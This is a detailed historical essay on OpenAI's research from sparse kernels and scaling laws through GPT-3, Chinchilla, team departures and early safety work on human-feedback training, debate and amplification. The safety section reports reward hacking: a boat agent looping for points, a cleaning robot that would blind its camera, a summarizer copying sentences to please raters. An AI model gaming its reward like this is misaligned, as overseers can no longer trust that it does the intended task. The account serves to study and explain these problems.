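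### From sparse kernels to the Sparse Transformer

A kernel is a short program that carries out one basic operation on a graphics processor. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying by tables of weights. The standard kernels multiplied every entry, including the zeros, so a network with mostly zero weights ran no faster than one of the same size with no zeros. In December 2017 Scott Gray, Alec Radford and Durk Kingma released kernels that skip the zeros, and described them in OpenAI's *Block Sparse GPU Kernels*.

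The kernels divide each table into square blocks of 8, 16 or 32 weights on a side, and the researcher chooses which blocks stay at zero. A layer that connects 4,096 units to 4,096 others has about 16.8 million weights, or 16,384 blocks of 32 by 32. If three quarters of the blocks are zero, the kernels do about a quarter of the computation.

Sparsity lets a researcher widen a network without adding weights. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of units, so a network five times as wide has the same number of weights if it keeps one connection in 25. Gray, Radford and Kingma built a sparse recurrent network with almost 20,000 units and arranged the connections so that information could get from any unit to any other in a few steps. On film reviews from IMDb, it lowered the record error rate from 5.91% to 5.01%. Text prediction improved only slightly, from 1.059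 to 1.048 bits per character. A deeper, sparse version of PixelCNN++, the algorithms team's autoregressive image model, improved from 2.92 to 2.90 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

They called these results "promising but not definitive". Kingma also said in The Register's *OpenAI uses cunning code to speed up GPU machine learning* (2017) that the kernels were too new for anyone to know when they helped. Sparse weights of this kind never became standard in large language models, but OpenAI soon applied a similar technique to a different part of the network.

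That part was attention, whose computing requirements grow with the square of the sequence length, n. In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) found that most layers of a 128-layer transformer trained on images attended to only a few positions. They therefore replaced full attention with two sparse patterns. In the first, each position attends to the l positions just before it, and in the second, to every l-th earlier position, with l close to √n.

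If n is 10,000 positions and l is 100, each position attends to about 100 others per pattern instead of up to 10,000. Position 9,950 does not attend to position 1,237 directly, but information from 1,237 can reach it in two steps. First, position 1,250 collects information from the 100 positions before it, which include 1,237. Then position 9,950 attends to position 1,250, because the two are a multiple of 100 apart. The total computation grows with n√n instead of n².

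The Sparse Transformer scored 2.80 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 (lower is better), against 2.92 for the original PixelCNN++. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, it scored 3.44, against 3.81 for Glow. On CIFAR-10 it was also slightly better than a transformer with full attention, which scored 2.82, and each training step took about 30% less time. The attention pattern used for images needed adjusting for text, where relevant words are not a fixed distance apart. On Wikipedia articles it scored 1.13 bits per byte, worse than full attention at 1.00. A second pattern, in which a few positions summarise each stretch of text for all later ones, scored 0.99.

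The main links to the 2017 kernels are that Gray and Radford worked on both projects and that both projects relied on special kernels that process blocks of numbers. But Child and colleagues did not cite the earlier paper, and they skipped comparisons between positions, whereas the 2017 kernels skipped weights.

The more important result for the algorithms team's kind of work was that one design handled images, text and five-second pieces of classical music. The team's earlier image models had parts made specifically for images, such as PixelCNN++'s distribution over brightness values. The general network beat them, although training it on the ImageNet photographs took 64 graphics processors a week.

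### The gradient noise scale

In 2017 Sutskever had argued that progress came from running one big experiment quickly on many processors. This is usually done by splitting each batch, the set of examples used in one training step, across the processors. More processors then mean larger batches, and at some point a larger batch stops helping. Researchers found that point by trial and error, and nobody could explain why it was about a thousand examples for some tasks and over a million for Dota.

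McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, showed how to estimate it. Sam McCandlish was an OpenAI Fellow, and Jared Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University. They started from the fact that a batch gives only a noisy estimate of the slope of the loss. If the batch is tiny, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes each step almost twice as useful. If the batch is huge, two random batches give nearly the same slope, so doubling it wastes computation. The change happens around the point where signal and noise are equal:

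B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the true slope, and tr(Σ) is the variance of the slopes of single examples, summed over all parameters. For a network with one parameter, a true slope of 2 and a standard deviation of 40 between examples, B_noise is 40²/2² = 400. The average slope over 400 examples has a standard deviation of 40/√400 = 2, which equals the true slope.

The formula comes from asking how far to step. If the loss curves by the same amount h in every direction, a step of size ε along the estimated slope changes the loss on average by

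−ε|G|² + ½ε²h(|G|² + tr(Σ)/B)

where B is the batch size. The first term is the progress, and the second is the harm from overshooting, which noise makes worse. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

where ΔL_max is the best possible improvement with no noise at all. With B_noise at 400, a batch of 40 achieves 9% of that improvement per step and a batch of 80 achieves 17%. A batch of 4,000 achieves 91%, and doubling it to 8,000 only raises this to 95%.

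Real losses do not curve equally in every direction, and McCandlish and colleagues admitted to "many unfounded assumptions", so they tested the noise scale on eight tasks. These included handwritten digits, ImageNet, Atari games, a variational autoencoder and Dota. The Dota team took the Dota measurements. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within roughly a factor of ten. It grew during training and tended to be larger for harder tasks.

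This was encouraging for a laboratory about to buy a lot of hardware, because it meant that more processors could work together on the problems OpenAI cared about. But faster training requires more data. Training at the critical batch size takes about twice the minimum number of steps and about twice the minimum amount of data. Beyond that size, extra processors save little time. The OpenAI Five team saw the same diminishing returns with its largest batches.

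### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how much language models improve with size. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (excluding the tables that represent words and positions) on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages, and recorded the loss, here the natural logarithm of the perplexity.

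When nothing else held the model back, the loss followed a power law in each of three quantities:

- L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, for N parameters
- L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, for D tokens of data
- L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, for C petaflop/s-days of compute, spent in the best way

In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, so the loss falls by 16% whatever the starting size. The table applies the first formula.

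| Parameters | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 16.9 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 7.3 |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 5.3 |

The last two rows go beyond the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained. The improvement is steady, but halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters and, by the third formula, about a million times as much compute.

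Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had already published power laws for several kinds of network in 2017. The OpenAI paper covered a much wider range for language and also recommended how to divide compute between model size and data. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 for the prediction and 4 for the gradients, so total compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For a fixed C, a larger model has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much data. It should also stop training early, when the loss is still about 10% above its final value. They estimated that this would take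 65% less compute than training a smaller model almost to the end.

They also found that a network's shape hardly mattered. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one shaped like GPT-2, with 48 narrower layers. This finding covered only variants of the transformer, so it was weak evidence against trying to invent better networks. The transformer had itself been a large improvement on an older recurrent design, which did just as well on the first tokens of a passage but clearly worse on later ones.

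I think the paper mattered most because it changed how a laboratory could plan. With a scaling law, researchers can train a series of cheap models, fit a line to the results and estimate how an expensive model will perform before paying to train it. This made small experiments more valuable than Sutskever had allowed in 2017, because they now provided the best argument for running a very large one.

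The laws predict a model's loss but not its abilities. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in the loss might hide sudden changes in ability, and said they had no theory to explain when the laws could be trusted. The formulas also contradict each other if extended to around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, where the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. Six years later, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offered a partial theory. It predicted the exponent for data from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token, both of which can be measured in text. The predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of text.

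### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI reported a test of the scaling laws on a far larger model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models. The largest, GPT-3, had 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, 113 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Its network was otherwise nearly the same as GPT-2's, except that it alternated full attention with sparse attention similar to that of Child and colleagues. The team used the gradient noise scale to choose the batch size, which was 3.2 million tokens for GPT-3.

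GPT-3's training text came mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers filtered the archive from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, partly by keeping pages that resembled text of known quality. They added books, Wikipedia and an enlarged version of GPT-2's training set, which together made up a larger share of the training than of the dataset. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, enough to cover Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the Common Crawl text at the proportions used.

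By the rule above, training GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or some 3,650 petaflop/s-days. This is nearly five times as much compute as OpenAI Five used and about 3,800 times as much as GPT-1 used. Training ran on part of a cluster that Microsoft supplied. The loss stayed close to the power law over another hundredfold increase in compute.

Brown and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a task from its prompt, without further training to update its parameters. They compared three set-ups, giving the model an instruction with no examples, with one example, or with as many examples as fitted into its context of 2,048 tokens, usually between 10 and 100.

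| Test | Best earlier result | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 68.0 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 68.0 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| StoryCloze: right ending for a story | 91.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 |
| HellaSwag: likely next event | 85.6 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| Natural Questions: real search queries | 44.5 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |

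All figures are percentages correct. Most of the earlier records belonged to systems trained on thousands of examples of the task, and GPT-3 beat the record on two of these five tests. It scored much higher than GPT-2 on every test. On CoQA, the test with conversations about a document, GPT-2 scored 55, while GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples and 85.0 with many. GPT-3 could also unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and write short news articles that people had trouble telling from real ones. It remained weak on some reading tests and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

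On LAMBADA, examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 percentage points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. As with GPT-2, testing only a small model would have been misleading. The loss had followed a smooth curve and did not reveal this difference.

GPT-3's size also made mistakes hard to correct. The team had tried to remove the test questions from the training text, but a bug left some of them in. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so the team measured the bug's effect instead and found that it was small on most tests.

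The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, compared with three for the sentiment neuron paper and four for the GPT-1 paper. At a workshop about GPT-3, one participant likened such models to particle accelerator experiments, which need many teams with different skills (*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, 2021).

### What Chinchilla corrected

For two years, other laboratories copied OpenAI's approach, building ever larger models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then tested this approach in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should make both about 3.2 times larger.

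They blamed the earlier result mainly on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Researchers usually shrink the steps gradually, and a model does best if the shrinking ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and estimated the results of shorter runs from losses recorded partway through longer ones, while the steps were still large. This made shorter runs look worse than they could have been and distorted the trade-off between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had checked that the schedule made little difference to models trained until they stopped improving, but they recommended stopping earlier than that. Many of their models were also very small, and the best model size turned out not to follow a perfectly straight line when plotted against computing power on logarithmic scales.

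Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for the two ways a model can fall short:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks only as the network is trained on more text.

To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as training DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. On a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It also took less compute to run because it was smaller.

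Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model as large as GPT-3 should have been trained on around 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times what GPT-3 got. For the compute OpenAI used, a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would have been close to the best choice. The correction has broadly held up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule as 20 tokens per parameter, against fewer than 2 for GPT-3, and notes that developers now often go far beyond 20 because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, disputed their confidence intervals, one of which ran only from 0.454 to 0.455.

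The power laws held up, but the recommended split of compute between model size and training data turned out to be wrong. OpenAI was right that increasing scale would improve results, but it paid for a larger network than it needed.

### Images and music

The group had worked on image models with many different designs, but now it mostly used large transformers. Its later projects differed mainly in how they turned their data into tokens.

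In April 2020 Prafulla Dhariwal, Glow's co-author, and his colleagues released Jukebox, which generates songs with singing. A second of CD-quality sound contains 44,100 numbers, too many even for sparse attention. Jukebox first uses a kind of variational autoencoder to compress the sound into tokens, each chosen from a fixed list of 2,048. At the highest compression, each token stands for 128 of the original numbers, so a second of music becomes about 345 tokens. A Sparse Transformer with 5 billion parameters learned from 1.2 million songs to predict these tokens, and smaller transformers filled in the detail. Training the main network took four weeks on 512 graphics processors, and generating one minute of music took about nine hours.

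Image GPT followed in June 2020. Mark Chen, Radford and their colleagues trained a network much like GPT-2 on small pictures, treating the pixels as a sequence of words, to find out whether it would learn useful descriptions of images. Xi Chen, Kingma and others had tried to get autoregressive models to do this in 2016 by adding a separate code, which Image GPT did not use. A simple classifier using the network's internal values got 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images right, so the idea worked, as it had with the sentiment neuron. But OpenAI estimated that the model needed about 2,500 processor-days of training, while a rival method designed for images could reach similar accuracy in about 70.

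DALL·E, announced in January 2021, generates pictures from captions. Aditya Ramesh and colleagues used another discrete autoencoder to compress each 256-by-256-pixel picture into 1,024 tokens. They placed up to 256 caption tokens before the picture tokens and trained a 12-billion-parameter transformer to predict the whole sequence, using 250 million captioned pictures from the internet. Given only a caption, the model generates the tokens of a matching picture.

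| Model | Year | Generates | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 2018 | faces | about 40 |
| Sparse Transformer | 2019 | small photographs | 64 |
| Jukebox, main network | 2020 | music | 512 |
| DALL·E | 2021 | pictures from captions | 1,024 |

The number of processors grew about 25-fold in less than three years, and the later ones were also faster. Jukebox and DALL·E both still used the older ideas, combining Kingma's autoencoder with the autoregressive principle of PixelCNN++. But one person could no longer try out a new model of this kind on a few machines and expect to compete with the best.

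### What happened to the teams

OpenAI has never published how much compute or how many people each team had, so the evidence for the shift is piecemeal and comes partly from its leaders' plans. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had to build three things in three years: its own AI hardware, a massive data centre, and the best software team, "mixing between algorithm development, public demonstrations, and safety". He wanted 300 people by the end of 2019 and 900 by the end of 2020. His plan still included algorithm development, but he did not mention language models.

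On 17 December 2018, Altman sent Musk an update, which OpenAI published in 2024. He began with Dota, writing that after a last tournament, part of the team would return to the one-on-one game with a method that learns to predict what will happen. He then discussed the robot hand and plans to mount two hands on two arms. After that he turned to language, where he hoped to have short stories and "a good dialogue bot" in the following year. OpenAI announced GPT-2 eight weeks after the email.

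The order may not mean much, because Altman was writing to someone who liked demonstrations and OpenAI blacked out a passage right after the part on language. The text after the redaction is about using unsupervised learning to build models that "can do hard things", such as never getting an image wrong when a person would get it right. The leaders therefore already hoped for more than chat from this work, but the email does not read like a plan to put most of the laboratory behind language models. Altman also mentioned a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft.

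In March 2019, OpenAI divided the capped-profit company's work into capabilities, safety and policy. Some basic research still happened under "capabilities", including the work on scaling laws. But the name refers to what a system can do, and researchers who wanted to understand something had to justify the project by its effect on what systems could do.

The journalist Karen Hao visited OpenAI in 2019 and published a profile in MIT Technology Review in February 2020, based on three days at the office and nearly three dozen interviews. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, described its approach to her as a portfolio of bets. The language team was betting that a system could learn about the world from text alone, while the robotics team was betting that it needed a body. Bets that did better would get more resources, until the teams merged into a single technical direction. Hao's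 sources also told her about a secret project to train one system on text, images and other data with enormous computing power. A small team had begun it, and others were expected to join.

Hao's account is the best contemporary description of how OpenAI chose between projects. It says that OpenAI intended from the start to concentrate its resources on one project, but had not decided which. Hao also wrote that OpenAI had almost always believed that the necessary techniques existed and only needed scaling up, and that most of its breakthroughs came from applying more compute to other laboratories' inventions. The claim about breakthroughs fits GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used Google's transformer, better than it fits Dota, which used OpenAI's own PPO. The claim about OpenAI's beliefs conflicts with a 2016 email in which Sutskever wrote that the field lacked key ideas. OpenAI's leaders probably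 did believe in scaling existing techniques by 2019, but people who join a laboratory late tend to assume that its current views were always held there.

She was harsher about the culture. In a passage copied into the forum post *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, she wrote that "fierce competitiveness and mounting pressure for ever more funding" had worn away the founding ideals of openness and collaboration. Many of her sources were anonymous because they feared retaliation, which makes their accounts hard to check.

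Hao expanded the argument in her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*. According to the summary by its publisher, Penguin Random House, OpenAI's idea of success required almost unprecedented amounts of chips, data and human labour. IBM's article on the book, *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, describes Brockman as the engineer who made the scaling happen and the transformer as the design that made it possible. A reviewer in The Nation (2025) noted that Hao had little direct access to the company. OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years after the profile, and later withdrew an invitation to interview employees. The book therefore depends heavily on people who chose to talk to her, a limitation that OpenAI partly caused.

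In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors, twice as many as Sutskever had asked for in 2017. By then, training a language model had replaced training the Dota system as OpenAI's largest run.

### The end of robotics and the departures

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020, a year after the hand solved the Rubik's cube, but the public learned of it only in July 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, the founding member who had led the work, explained on a podcast that progress was fastest where there was plenty of data, and robotics did not have enough. He said the team had originally expected to get very far with data the robots generated themselves. OpenAI told the press that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, were leading to faster progress.

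These reasons are plausible. A physical robot hand produces data slowly and breaks, whereas the internet already contained trillions of words. The hand's results had also been mediocre for the effort. OpenAI moved the robotics team to other projects instead of dismissing it, and Zaremba went on to lead Codex, a version of GPT trained to write programs.

Nothing comparable marks the end of the algorithms team. OpenAI does not seem to have announced that it closed the team, and most of its probable core members simply left:

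- **Xi Chen** left in 2017 with Pieter Abbeel and two others to found Embodied Intelligence, later called Covariant, a company that taught robots to handle objects.
- **Durk Kingma** moved to Google in 2018. He does not appear to have explained why in public.
- **Tim Salimans** also went to Google, after helping to write the GPT-1 paper, and again without a public explanation that is easy to find.
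- **Prafulla Dhariwal** stayed, and worked on Jukebox and GPT-3.

The dates of these departures don't support reading them as a protest against scale. Chen left before the first GPT, and Kingma and Salimans left before GPT-2 and the scaling laws, when Dota still used the most compute. Those who went to Google were also joining a company with far more processors. Kingma and Salimans both continued to work on generative models there. They may have found more room for that work, better pay, or a job closer to home, but without a statement from either of them, we can't tell why they left.

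### One decision or several?

OpenAI's shift from ideas to scale took more than one decision. The leaders came closest to a single decision in their 2017 emails, when they concluded that OpenAI could not succeed without far more hardware. But they wanted the hardware for self-play and Dota. If OpenAI had simply carried out its January 2018 plan, it would have scaled up competing agents in simulations.

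OpenAI took another two to three years to choose what to scale. GPT-2 made language look promising in 2019, the scaling laws gave a reason to expect more from it in early 2020, and GPT-3 confirmed the prediction a few months later. OpenAI then began selling access to GPT-3 through a restricted service, and its robotics work ended that autumn. Each step made the next more likely, because OpenAI had promised its investors a return and had a 10,000-processor machine, and so would look for a project large enough to use it.

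There is no record of OpenAI deciding to give up basic research, and researchers such as McCandlish and Kaplan could still answer general questions, though theirs were about how large models behave. After 2018, OpenAI no longer had a team dedicated to questions like the one behind Glow, which was whether a reversible network could match the best image models. By 2020, Glow's co-author was training transformers on hundreds of processors.

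## Safety research inside the laboratory, 2016–2021

Altman had called safety "a first-class requirement" in his June 2015 plan, but a year later it was still unclear what researchers could do about it day to day. Much of the public discussion concerned superintelligent machines that nobody could build or test. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) looked for problems that people could already study with ordinary machine learning. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah were then at Google Brain, and Schulman was the only author from OpenAI. Amodei joined OpenAI that summer, and Paul Christiano, a co-author at Berkeley, followed later.

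"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed accidents, cases where a designer has a task in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. Its running example was a robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | How the cleaning robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the fastest route |
| Reward hacking | Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera |
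| Scalable oversight | It has to tell rubbish from lost phones, but can't ask people about every object |
| Safe exploration | It tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Simple remedies tend to create new problems. A robot that loses reward whenever the room changes would have a reason to avoid breaking the vase, but also to stop people from moving the furniture. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the categories to real cases, focusing particularly on aspects that such frameworks leave out.

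OpenAI soon had its own example of reward hacking, which Amodei and Jack Clark described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The laboratory was using Universe to train an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players. Amodei and Clark thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this.

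### Learning from human preferences

Six months later, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published a way to provide that feedback. People can easily recognise a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. They also can't sit beside an agent and score every move, because it may need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict what a person would prefer. Three processes run at the same time:

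1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The computer picks pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices so far.

The reward model gives a number r̂ to each moment of a clip. Adding these up gives a total R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

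P(1 ≻ 2) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If the totals are 3 and 1, this is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. The loss is −log P for the clip the person chose, so it is 0.13 if they chose the first and 2.13 if they chose the second. In the second case, training would lower R₁ and raise R₂. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.84.

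They tested the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat a standard algorithm that used the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

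A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the move after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The task had no built-in score, the researchers made the comparisons themselves, and the evidence of success is a video, so this was more of a demonstration than a measurement. The method was cheap, with an Atari run costing about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the American minimum wage.

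When the researchers collected all the judgements at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its rallies went on endlessly. A reward model only estimates what people want, and an agent can exploit its errors just as the boat exploited the targets. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

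This was basic research. The experiments used Gym and Schulman's TRPO algorithm, which shows that OpenAI's safety work was connected to its other research.

### Two proposals for harder tasks

The preference method only works if people can tell good behaviour from bad. In 2018 OpenAI researchers proposed two ways to supervise a system on tasks too hard for people to judge directly.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game in which two copies of an AI system answer a question and then take turns criticising each other. A person decides which one was more truthful and useful, and training rewards the winner. Suppose one copy, Alice, gives the wrong number of primes below a million. The judge can't count them, but the other copy, Bob, can ask for separate counts for each half of the range and point to a half where Alice is wrong. After about 20 halvings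 they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues said was a question for experiments. Their own experiment used handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. When two competing agents chose which six pixels the judge saw, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. This is little evidence of whether people can judge arguments about, for example, economic policy. The theory also had a gap, because an honest debater might have needed an exponential number of steps to defend a true answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed new rules under which a manageable number is enough. Researchers were still developing the idea in 2025, when *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* appeared.

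*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced the other proposal, iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer in a single step. This makes the copies slightly better, so they and the person can answer harder questions together in the next round.

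The researchers tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A fixed program split up the problems instead of a person. It had to supply only tens of thousands of examples, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real problems.

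### From robots to language models

Both proposals ultimately required systems that could argue or answer questions in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues had used images partly because the dialogue programs of 2018 were too weak. GPT-2 made it possible to move to text.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For each prompt x, a worker chose the best of four continuations. A reward model r learned from these choices, and PPO then trained the language model to maximise

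R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where y is the new text, π is the model in training and ρ is the original model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from natural text. If β is 0.1 and some text has become 100 times more probable than it was under the original model, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46. Without the penalty, the model wrote strings of gibberish that the reward model happened to rate highly.

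For simple changes of style, 5,000 choices were enough. Workers preferred the new model's cheerful continuations to the original's 88% of the time. Summarising was harder, and even after 60,000 choices the model mostly copied whole sentences from its source, doing so 98% of the time with news articles. Workers still preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, by 84% to 16%. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check. Ziegler and colleagues admitted that the workers had judged something different from the quality they wanted. The result was close to reward hacking, because the model earned reward by suiting the workers' habits, much as the boat had by hitting targets in its game.

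A bug introduced while reorganising the code produced a worse result. It reversed the sign of the reward, so the model trained towards whatever people liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model kept writing natural English. Workers had been giving very low ratings to sexually explicit text, as instructed, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested that any worker should be able to stop a run, just as Toyota's factory workers can halt the assembly line by pulling a cord.

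A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) addressed the copying problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, mainly by managing the workers better. They trained the workers in detail, answered their questions in a chat room and collected the comparisons in large batches, which made bad data easier to catch. Workers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The team used about 65,000 comparisons to train models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the smaller model's advantage came from writing longer summaries.

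The researchers, who cared about more than summaries, wrote that mistakes would become subtler and more dangerous as people gave AI systems more important tasks.

OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3 and to almost any request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and took most of their prompts from customers. Training had three stages:

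1. Contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate answers of this kind.
2. For 33,000 prompts, they ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. PPO trained the language model against the reward model, using another 31,000 prompts.

The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks that required using only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, it was no less biased than GPT-3, and it wrote more toxic text when told to be as biased as possible. Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it followed harmful instructions.

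The InstructGPT paper also specified whose preferences the model had learned. The contractors mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written, and the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. InstructGPT was therefore "aligned" only with these groups, in the sense that it did what they intended.

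### Does safety research need the largest models?

By 2019 OpenAI's safety researchers depended on language models that other staff were scaling up. Some people thought this was the right way to do safety research, while others feared it made the danger worse.

The argument for working with the most capable models is that some problems can't be studied without them. A model that can't write a passable summary won't learn to copy because judges reward it, and a debate between incoherent programs isn't a useful test of the method. Ouyang and colleagues added that work on current systems shows quickly which methods fail and forces safety researchers to keep up with the field. They also worried about an "alignment tax". If making a model safer makes it worse at its job, companies may not use the safety method, so someone has to show that it works on a model people want to use. InstructGPT lost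 some performance on standard tests, but the researchers recovered most of it by mixing ordinary next-word prediction into the training.

Critics reply that building more powerful models in order to study them brings forward the dangers the laboratory is worried about, because it shows rivals what is possible and gives investors a reason to fund the next model. In August 2020 someone on a forum about AI risk asked whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risks, and a thread from that December, titled *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, links to the question. Some safety methods also make models more useful. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that learning from human feedback mattered for both capability and safety, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse. They also acknowledged that their approach did not directly address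 problems that would arise only in systems more capable than people.

The experiments required capable models but seldom the largest, so they support OpenAI's argument for working at the frontier only in part. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 half the size of the largest. Stiennon and colleagues used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-3, and InstructGPT's best-known result comes from its smallest model. Safety researchers could have learned most of this from models slightly behind the frontier. They would still have needed someone to train the models and give them access, and few laboratories could do that in 2019.

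The two main training runs for the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of what GPT-3 had taken. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was at the time more cost-effective than spending more on larger models.

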